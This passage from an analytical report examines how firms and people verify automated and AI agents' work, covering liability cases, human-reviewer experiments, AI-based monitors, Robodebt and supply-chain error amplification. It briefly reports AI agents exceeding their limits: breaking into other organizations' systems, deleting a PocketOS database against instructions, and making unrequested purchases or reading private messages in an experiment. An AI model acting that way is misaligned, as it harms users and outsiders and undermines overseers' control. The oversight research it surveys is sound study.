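| Checkers also lose experience | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40% | +30 points |

The gap is an imperfect measure of the danger. It is negative at the start, even though 16% of tasks are already ones that agents can do but that have no affordable check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this, but their equation for how far agents drift from human intentions depends on the gap, so it would give zero drift in the first row.

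They treat the harm from unchecked work as an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. Its size is

(1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share that people can verify, and τ, from 0 to 1, is how well the agents' work matches what people intended. With 1,000 units of work, 60% of it verifiable and τ at 0.9, the harm is 40 units. If the agents' work doubles and only half of it is verifiable, the harm rises to 100. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Trojan Horse" externality, because the bad work passes automated tests and looks valid until its consequences appear.

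Better instructions cannot remove the problem entirely. Hadfield and Koh compare setting an agent's goals to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation, so a firm cannot be sure what goals its agent is pursuing.

#### Fewer juniors, fewer checkers

In the model, automation could also shrink the supply of checkers, because people gain experience by doing routine work and lose it unless they keep practicing. In the long run, the stock of experience equals the amount of practice divided by the rate at which experience fades, so halving the practice that junior staff get eventually halves experience and doubles the cost of checking. If experience fades by 10% a year, half of that decline takes about seven years, so a firm that stopped hiring juniors might not notice the damage for some time.

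Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated in jobs where AI mostly replaced people's work instead of assisting it. This is evidence that fewer people are starting such careers, but not that checking has become worse. Simulated practice might also replace some of the lost experience, much as pilots train in flight simulators.

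When the remaining experts correct an agent's work, developers can use the corrections as data to automate more of what the experts do.

#### AI that checks AI

Firms could use another AI system to do the checking, which becomes cheaper as computing capacity grows. But if the two systems are built in similar ways, the checker may miss the same mistakes that the agent tends to make.

In the $2 example, suppose an AI check costs one cent but misses 80% of errors. It is still worth having because it reduces the average harm per decision from $5 to $4. But if managers treat it as a full check and feel safe enough to double the number of decisions from one million to two million, the total harm rises from $5 million to $8 million. A firm can measure its checker's miss rate by planting known errors and counting how many it catches, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

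### What the model proves and what it assumes

Catalini and colleagues prove four propositions, but the proofs rest on equations they chose, not on measurements. The status of their main claims varies:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| With enough computing, agents can do every task cheaply | Proved from the assumed cost formula |
| Less human practice makes checking more expensive | Proved, if wages stay fixed and automation displaces practice |
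| Larger checking budgets bring more tasks within reach of a check | Proved |
| Firms that bear only part of the harm check too little | Derived briefly for identical firms |
| AI checkers make agents drift further from human intentions | Assumed, through a penalty of unspecified size |
| The economy may become "hollow", with high output of little real value | Conjecture |

The second claim depends on how experts' pay rises with experience. In a later extension, pay rises faster than experience, so the formula implies that a more experienced checker costs more per task. A loss of experience would then make checking cheaper, the reverse of the earlier result. Which version is closer to the truth depends on how wages respond when experts become scarce, and the model does not determine that.

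The propositions also don't prove that the gap must keep widening, which depends on checking improving more slowly than automation. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time people need to check AI's work as fixed by biology, but in the paper itself, better tools can shorten it. Some checks are already much easier than the work they check. For example, a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof regardless of how it was found. If firms arrange more of their work so that errors show up early, verification costs could fall quickly too.

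Another weakness of the model is that nobody has measured its main quantities, such as the checking budget or the penalty for shared blind spots. Catalini and colleagues offer the flash crash and Zillow as early examples of hidden risk leading to losses. Zillow is a weak example because its own shareholders bore most of the loss.

### Reputation and insurance

A firm that harms its customers may lose them, which gives it a reason to check even without a lawsuit. AXA Rosenberg lost clients this way. But reputational pressure works only if outsiders can trace the harm to the firm, and AXA Rosenberg's clients could not do so for more than two years. The pressure is stronger on a shop that sells at visibly wrong prices than on a lender whose software wrongly rejects applicants, since each applicant sees only one decision.

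Insurance can lead a firm to take precautions before anything goes wrong. Suppose the law required the firm with $2 million of capital to insure against the whole $20 million loss. Without the safeguard, a fair premium would be at least $200,000 a year. If the insurer could confirm that the $50,000 safeguard worked, it could charge far less, and the owners would have a good reason to buy the safeguard. Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to compete mainly on their ability to guarantee what their agents do, a business they call "liability-as-a-service".

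But the insurer has verification costs too, because it must find out whether the safeguard exists and how often similar systems fail. Catalini and colleagues therefore want standard incident reports and records of agents' actions that an auditor can follow. They also warn that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks, which would hit much of the economy at once.

### What large companies disclose

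Insurers and investors have little public information to work with. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 companies for statements that acknowledged any of 24 risks from AI. The companies were the world's 100 largest by stock market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 70%. Among the top 100, the figures for some of the risks were:

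| Risk | Companies acknowledging it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35 |
| AI that performs unreliably | 18 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6 |
| Several AI agents interacting | 1 |

Unreliable performance is the risk closest to the failures in this report. Fewer than a fifth of the largest companies mentioned it, although 96 of them use AI in their operations or products.

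Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks but only 68 acknowledged any such risk, so at least three described measures without naming a risk. Saeri and colleagues found that companies rarely linked a measure to the risk it was meant to reduce, so an outsider cannot judge whether the measure is adequate.

These figures show what companies publish, not how much they check. A firm may manage a risk well and not report it, or report a risk and do nothing about it. Saeri and colleagues emailed 178 of the companies to invite corrections, and 16 replied. The sample also leaves out unlisted companies and small firms, which are more likely to be fragile.

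Saeri and colleagues see signs that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to others. Yet discrimination is the risk companies acknowledge most often, even though its victims are mostly outsiders, possibly because many countries already let those victims sue.

### How liability changes the sum

Liability makes the firm pay for harm to outsiders. In the $2 example, a firm that had to compensate everyone in full would face an expected cost of $5 per decision and would choose to check. Even partial compensation could be enough. If the firm pays a share f of outsiders' losses, checking pays when

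$1 + f × $4 > $2

so f has to exceed 25%. If only one victim in ten receives full compensation, the firm's expected cost is $1.40 per decision, and it still saves money by not checking.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

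The award was about C$812, including interest and fees. If checking each answer cost C$2, the checks would save money only if more than one answer in 406 led to a similar award. Most customers would not go to a tribunal over such a sum, and the decision does not bind other courts, so the ruling alone gives an airline little financial reason to check every answer. It could still justify a cheaper safeguard, such as having the chatbot quote the fare policy word for word.

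In the United States, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has also refused to treat software as separately to blame. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he argued that nobody asks what to do about a tool when it does what someone told it to do (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). He promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). Ferguson said that when companies had claimed an AI system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed instructions.

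Five days later, an FTC official announced an investigation of AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, after agents broke into other organizations' systems. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone.

Ferguson's position has limits. In 2024 he opposed an FTC case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, because he did not think a company was liable merely for making a tool that others might misuse. Koenig (2026) reports in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* that Ferguson told lawmakers in April that the agency should not oversee AI in general. His Austin remarks are not law, as Brinsa points out, and a court would still have to decide who caused the harm in each case.

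His argument is strongest when an agent follows its instructions. It is less clear who should pay when an agent breaks them, as one did when it deleted a database at the software company PocketOS. The firm that deployed the agent, the developer of the model and the company that supplied the access could each blame the others. Some laws also depend on intent. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that American hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that one of the main statutes requires a person to gain access intentionally.

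Liability also usually applies only after the damage is done. Ferguson told another committee that the FTC would "address problems as they arise", according to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*. The prospect of paying can change a firm's behavior beforehand, but only if the firm expects victims to trace the harm and expects to have money left to pay them. Detailed logs make harm easier to trace. To ensure that money is available, Catalini and colleagues propose that firms using highly autonomous agents post financial guarantees in proportion to the harm they could cause. A firm with $2 million of capital would then have to find a backer to guarantee the other $18 million, and the backer would want to know how the firm checks its software.

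## Can human reviewers catch the errors?

Firms that must show how they check their software often say that a person reviews the output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues studied 86 AI agent systems in use and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. People who blame a loss on missing controls also often recommend a human reviewer, while critics reply that reviewers soon stop checking.

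### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, makes the classic case against relying on human supervisors. It discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and handle the rest. The operator therefore gets the rare, hard cases but no longer does the routine work that used to provide practice. When the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

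Supervisors also do not know what is happening in the process when they have to step in. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a supervisor who has to act at once has no time for this. Knight Capital's engineers had to act at once when their router malfunctioned, and their attempt to repair it made the fault worse.

Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Industrial plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

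Bainbridge argued that if a computer weighs more information than a person can, and does it faster, a supervisor cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can only judge whether they look acceptable. Yet the firm may have bought the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task.

Her paper contains little data of its own, but its advice on fast failures is still sound. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. The same reasoning supports hard limits in trading. Her final irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

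### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as when a buyer approves an inflated restocking order. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Neither error requires laziness. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that Parasuraman and Manzey, in a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, attributed automation bias to how people divide limited attention.

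Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to warnings because most of them are false or trivial. Citigroup's trader, who overrode a list of 711 alerts, may have suffered from it. It happens partly because, when real danger is rare, even a fairly accurate alarm gives mostly false warnings.

Figures from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* can illustrate this. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and its "auto mode" uses a second AI model to check its actions. A fast filter flags doubtful actions, and a slower stage rechecks them. The last three rows below assume that 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous.

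| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Real alarms | 93 | 83 |
| False alarms | 8,492 | 400 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 92 | 1 in 6 |

A person who approved every action the fast filter flagged would be right 99% of the time. The two-stage check misses more of the dangerous actions, but a person would have reason to take its alarms seriously. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 real cases.

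### Recruiters with better and worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, reports the best-known experiment on inattentive reviewers. He hired 181 professional recruiters to go through 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates above a certain level of mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international skills survey, so he knew each candidate's real score. He randomly assigned each recruiter to receive no AI advice or advice that was about 75%, 85% or more than 99% accurate, and told those who received advice how accurate to expect it to be. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback. The results cover the other 32, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

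| AI advice | Correct decisions | Score from 1 to 10, counting confidence | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| About 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| About 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Over 99% accurate | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that better AI can make people "fall asleep at the wheel". Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 50% longer on each application, which supports his conclusion. The evidence on accuracy is less convincing, because the one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Only the score that takes confidence into account shows a clearer gap, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the analysis.

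Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this gap would appear again if the experiment were repeated. He also points out that the 85% AI would have done far better without a recruiter. For the recruiters to finish almost 11 points below it, they must have overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones per 100 applications. So besides checking too little, the recruiters rejected good advice, and even those with near-perfect advice ignored it about 15% of the time.

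Dell'Acqua's mathematical model shows how more accurate AI could lead to worse decisions. In the model, a reviewer checks the AI's work only if the AI is wrong often enough to justify the effort. Suppose a careful check always gives the right answer, and the reviewer thinks it worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than 10% of the time. The reviewer would check everything from an 85% accurate AI and get every decision right, but would stop checking a 95% accurate AI and get only 95% right. This is the verification-cost argument applied to one person instead of a firm. However, the recruiters' own judgment was right only 72% of the time, so more effort would not have guaranteed them a better decision.

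A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Working together tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

These results come from weaker systems than today's. Dell'Acqua's algorithms were simple predictors, and most of the systems in the meta-analysis predate AI agents. As AI improves, overriding it without good reason does more harm. But a recruiter who receives one recommendation at a time has a different task from someone supervising an agent that takes hundreds of actions in a row.

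### People supervising agents

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic earlier reported 93%. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which suggests that they read some of what they are asked to approve.

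Anthropic tested reviewers' attention by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is not much higher than the 3% of all requests that real users refuse.

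The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Testers refused just six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results when it made the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

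An independent experiment found more careful supervisors. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each person used one of three permission systems:

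| Permission system | Requests per person | Approval rate for unrequested actions | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| AI model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The people who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the agent's requests. They felt as much in control as the other groups did.

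Yan's participants refused far more often than Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that Yan described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, while a programmer sees a technical command. The unrequested actions were mild, and some participants may have welcomed them. Between 84% and 100% of each group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the group that set rules, which weakens the comparison between the groups.

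Unclear requests also cause trouble outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent's request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

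Finished work is even harder to judge than a single action. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent produced either correct code, code that visibly failed a test, or code with a "silent" defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In earlier interviews, one regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

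Better displays may not help reviewers catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using an agent that browses the web. In one task, users asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. Each study had only 12 participants, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected.

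### Robodebt: an agency that removed its reviewers

Reviewers in these experiments mostly had to judge an output by looking at it. Australia's welfare agency once had reviewers who did more, but its Robodebt scheme largely removed them. In July 2023, a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported on what followed.

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the benefits agency, while employers reported annual totals to the tax office. Agency staff used to investigate about 20,000 of the most serious mismatches a year. They questioned the recipient and, where necessary, obtained pay records from the employer.

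From 2015, a computer program did most of this work. If it had no details for each fortnight, it spread the total earnings evenly over the period the employer had reported, which was often the whole year. Consider someone who earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, or $2,000 in each, and then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13. The program divides $26,000 by 26 and assumes earnings of $1,000 in every fortnight:

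| | Actual earnings | Earnings assumed by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 13 fortnights in work | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Each of 13 fortnights on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |

Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, the first $100 of earnings doesn't affect it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. The program calculates that the person should have received only $50 a fortnight. It claims back $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,850, although the person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose earnings were steady, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

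The scheme also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. The agency sent letters telling them to confirm or correct their income online, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they did not answer or could not find their payslips, the program used the average. The agency had largely stopped asking employers for records, so recipients had to do the checking themselves and disprove debts that the government was legally supposed to establish. Many also had to pay a 10% recovery fee. At its peak the scheme started about 20,000 cases a week, as many as staff had previously handled in a year.

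In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to the cabinet in 2015 nevertheless said that no new legislation was needed. In 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals began ruling that averages could not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a public test in court, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method on everyone else. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised against the method, but officials left its advice in draft. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

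By then the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It agreed to repay what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. A class action settlement added A$112 million in compensation in 2021, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The old reviewers were useful because they could obtain the payslips. A reviewer who saw only the program's average would have had nothing to compare it with. Programmers who ran general tests on silently faulty code had a similar problem. But bringing back the old staff would not have been enough, because officials let the program continue even though lawyers and tribunal members found the error. The error was noticed almost immediately, yet the program took more than four years to halt. This delay fits better with the view that managers cause the losses than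 with the view that controls were missing.

### Comparing the remedies

**Sampling** can catch a run of identical errors, like the retailer's underpriced orders, even when reviewers are inattentive. If a reviewer catches a share q of faulty decisions, the chance of catching at least one in n checks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A reviewer who notices an error 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 20 copies of the same error. At a 5% rate, the reviewer would have to see 59 copies for the same chance. These figures hold only if each check is an independent chance to notice the error. If the error looks plausible every time, as a silent defect does, a reviewer who misses one copy will probably miss the rest. In that case, the sample has to include a comparison with outside evidence, such as a payslip or a supplier's invoice.

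A firm can test its human reviewers, as well as its AI checkers, by planting known errors in the material they review. If it plants 50 errors and reviewers catch seven, their true catch rate is probably between about 7% and 26%, which is precise enough to show that the review is not working. Experts have also done poorly on such tests. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted.

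Planted errors might also improve reviewers' attention by making errors less rare, though the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that they can measure how well reviewers catch errors. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it and do the work themselves as well as checking it. A firm can reduce that risk by telling reviewers right after each test that the error was planted.

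**Asking for fewer, better-chosen approvals** has had mixed results. Anthropic's testers did worse as requests piled up, which suggests that cutting the number would help. But in Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 requests instead of 18 refused no more of the actions nobody had asked for, although seven of their 10 requests were for such actions. People also have to understand what they are approving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends showing whether an action can be reversed. It also warns against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect fatigue.

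The choice of what to review can greatly affect the workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference that a firm would miss if it compared them on accuracy alone. *Trusting the Tool* reports that reviewers rely too much on the machine less often when they write down their own answer before seeing its answer. This takes more time, so it suits a few large decisions better than many small ones.

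**Giving reviewers the power to stop the system** has support from case histories but not from controlled experiments like these. The tribunal members could cancel one person's debt but not the program that produced it, and the employee who found AXA Rosenberg's coding error could not overrule the chairman. In both cases the reviewers found the error, but the harm continued. The power to stop the system doesn't help a reviewer who misses the error, so a firm needs the other remedies as well.

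None of these makes a person a dependable last check on a single fast, expensive mistake. The evidence favors a hard limit for that purpose, with people setting its level and investigating what it blocks.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, notice when it behaves abnormally, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Under a separate article, organizations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

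Article 14's requirements are close to what the case histories recommend, but the experiments give reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or require tests with planted errors. An organization could therefore train its reviewers and install a stop button, and still have reviewers who approve almost everything.

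These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Act will cover software like the recruiters' AI, but most pricing, stock-ordering and trading programs are not on its high-risk list. Decisions about public benefits are on the list. However, a program as simple as Robodebt's, whose central calculation was a division by 26, might not be covered, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people.

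## Do errors grow along an automated supply chain?

Even a firm that reviews its own software carefully receives other firms' errors, because those errors arrive as ordinary orders. If a shop's program orders too much, the wholesaler sees strong demand and cannot easily tell that it is false. Swings in orders also tend to widen on the way from shop to factory, which is called the bullwhip effect. *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, reports that executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name. They had noticed that parents bought Pampers diapers at a fairly steady rate, while retailers' orders fluctuated and wholesalers' orders fluctuated even more.

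### The beer game

The best-known demonstration is the beer game, a classroom exercise from MIT. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory that supply one brand of beer. Each week, every player fills orders from the next firm down the chain and decides how much to order from the next firm up. The factory, which has no supplier, decides how much to brew. Keeping a case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and owing a case to a customer costs $1. Beer arrives three or four weeks after a player orders it, or later if the supplier has run out. The players are not allowed to talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

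In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analyzed 11 supply-chain games played by 44 students and executives, chosen from records of 48 games after he discarded those with serious bookkeeping errors. Customer demand changed only once, rising from four cases a week to eight in the fifth week, but the factory's orders reached an average peak of 32 cases a week. Stocks ran out along the chain, and when the late deliveries arrived they piled up in the warehouses. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple, well-tuned ordering rule that used the same information.

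The players' main mistake was to lose track of beer they had already ordered. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. He estimated that players counted, on average, only 34% of the goods on order. A player who wants 40 cases in total, in stock or on order, and has 10 in the warehouse and 30 on order needs nothing more. But if the player counts only 10 of the 30 cases on order, 20 will seem to be missing. Most players blamed outside events for the swings that their own orders had caused.

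Sterman also replaced the players with a program that followed the ordering rule he had fitted to their decisions. Costs fell by only about 5%. The program was more consistent than the people, but it undercounted the goods on order just as they did. A firm that builds its ordering software by copying its buyers' habits can expect a similar result.

### Why sensible ordering rules amplify demand

Lee et al. (1997) identified four operational causes of the bullwhip effect, and none of them requires anyone to make a mistake:

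- Forecasting: when orders rise, a firm raises its forecast and orders extra to build up its stock.
- Batching: a shop that orders one truckload a month looks to its supplier like a customer who buys a great deal in one week and nothing in the next three.
- Price changes: customers stock up during a promotion and buy little afterwards.
- Rationing: if a supplier shares out scarce goods according to the size of each order, its customers order more than they need.

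Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed these causes from the beer game and told every player how demand would vary, but the bullwhip effect still appeared. So ordering rules and human habits can each produce it alone.

Chen and colleagues calculated how much forecasting contributes. In their model, a retailer forecasts weekly demand by averaging its last p weeks of sales. It keeps a target stock of L weeks' forecast demand, where L is the lead time, the number of weeks a delivery takes. Each week it replaces what it sold and adjusts for any change in the target. As the latest week enters the average, the oldest one drops out, so

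order = (1 + L/p) × latest week's sales − (L/p) × sales p weeks earlier

If sales vary independently from week to week, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a lead time of four weeks and an eight-week average, the ratio is 2.5. If the next two firms up the chain use the same rule and see only their own customers' orders, the ratios multiply, as the two Amazon booksellers' price rules did. If every firm can see what shoppers buy, each can use that to forecast, and only the lead times add up.

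The same rule also shows what happens to an error. Say a pricing mistake leads a shop to sell eight extra units in a single week:

| | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio, sales data not shared | 2.5 | at least 6.25 | at least 15.6 |
| Variance ratio, sales data shared | 2.5 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Extra units ordered after the mistake, data not shared | 12 | 18 | 27 |
| Extra units ordered after the mistake, data shared | 12 | 16 | 20 |

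Eight weeks later, the week of false sales drops out of the averages and orders fall below normal. If the firms do not share data, orders at the distributor fall 27 units below normal. Sharing data reduces the overreaction but cannot prevent it, because the shared figures include the false sales.

These ratios compare variances, so a ratio of 15.6 means that orders typically swing about four times as widely as sales. That figure is a minimum, and following the rule week by week gives a ratio of about 24 for the distributor. The model does let firms return unwanted stock free of charge, but Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest that this assumption matters little. The minimum is lower when demand drifts slowly than when it jumps about. For the retailer, it falls from 2.5 to about 1.9 if the correlation between one week's sales and the next is 0.9.

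A firm can reduce the effect on its own by forecasting from a longer period. Averaging 16 weeks instead of eight cuts the retailer's ratio to 1.6, but the retailer then responds more slowly to real changes in demand. If it never updates its target, it passes demand on unchanged.

### When the stock record is wrong

Automatic reordering can also fail by ordering nothing. A typical program subtracts each sale from a recorded stock level and reorders when the record falls to a set reorder point. Theft, breakage and misplaced goods reduce the real stock but not the record.

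Suppose a shop sells ten units of a product a day, and a program reorders when the stock record falls to 30. The shop also loses one unit every ten days, or 1% of sales, without noticing. After 300 days the record is 30 units too high, and soon afterwards the shelf is empty while the record still shows just over 30. The shop has nothing to sell, so the record stops falling and the program never reorders. If staff count the stock only at the end of the year, the 30 missing units lead to about 650 missed sales, or 18% of the year's total.

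Yun Kang and Stanley Gershwin reported similar results from simulations in 2005. Unrecorded stock losses equal to 1% of demand led to shortages that reduced sales by 17%, and losses of 2.4% reduced sales by half. At the retailer they studied, inventory records exactly matched the real stock for only about half of the products in an average store.

The error then spreads to the supplier, which sees that the shop has stopped buying. The shop's forecasting program may also treat the weeks without sales as low demand and order too little even after someone corrects the record.

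An ordinary control would catch many of these cases. If a product normally sells ten units a day and customers buy independently, a day without a sale happens by chance about once in 22,000 days, so a program could alert staff after a single such day. Errors are harder to detect for slow sellers. A product that sells once every five days has a 5% chance of going 15 days without a sale. Many alerts would therefore be false, and someone would have to walk to the shelf to check each one. For those products, the time needed for checks is a better explanation of why errors persist than a missing control.

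### Nike's planning software

In June 2000 Nike began using demand-planning software from i2 Technologies to forecast sales and plan its factory orders. Nike ended up with too many slow-selling shoes and too few popular ones. In February 2001 it announced that the problem would cost about $100 million in sales that quarter, and its share price fell by about a fifth.

The two companies disagreed about the cause. Nike's chief executive complained publicly that this was what the company had got for $400 million, the cost of its whole supply-chain project. i2 replied that its software made up only about a tenth of that cost, and that Nike had customized it heavily and had not followed i2's advice on introducing it. Nike executives later told CIO magazine that the software had been slow and buggy, but that Nike had also not trained its planners well enough before switching it on.

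Nike and i2 each had a reputation to protect, and no independent investigator determined whose account was correct. If i2 was right, Nike's managers caused much of the loss by rushing. Even by Nike's account, an ordinary control such as a longer trial alongside the old system might have exposed the bad forecasts before factories acted on them.

The case does not show that the error grew along the chain. The error began in Nike's own forecasts and caused damage because shoes take months to make and ship, so correcting a forecast could not undo orders that factories had already filled. Nike survived easily, since $100 million was about 1% of its annual sales, but a small shoe company that ordered the wrong stock for a whole season might not have.

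### AI agents in the beer game

Conventional ordering software at least gives the same answer when it receives the same figures. An agent built on a language model may not. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had agents play all four roles in the beer game. Each agent saw its own firm's stock, backlog and incoming order, and replied with the number of cases to buy. The researchers compared the costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech:

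| Who ran the chain | Cost over 20 weeks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, an older model | 7,093 |
| Student teams, average | 3,207 |
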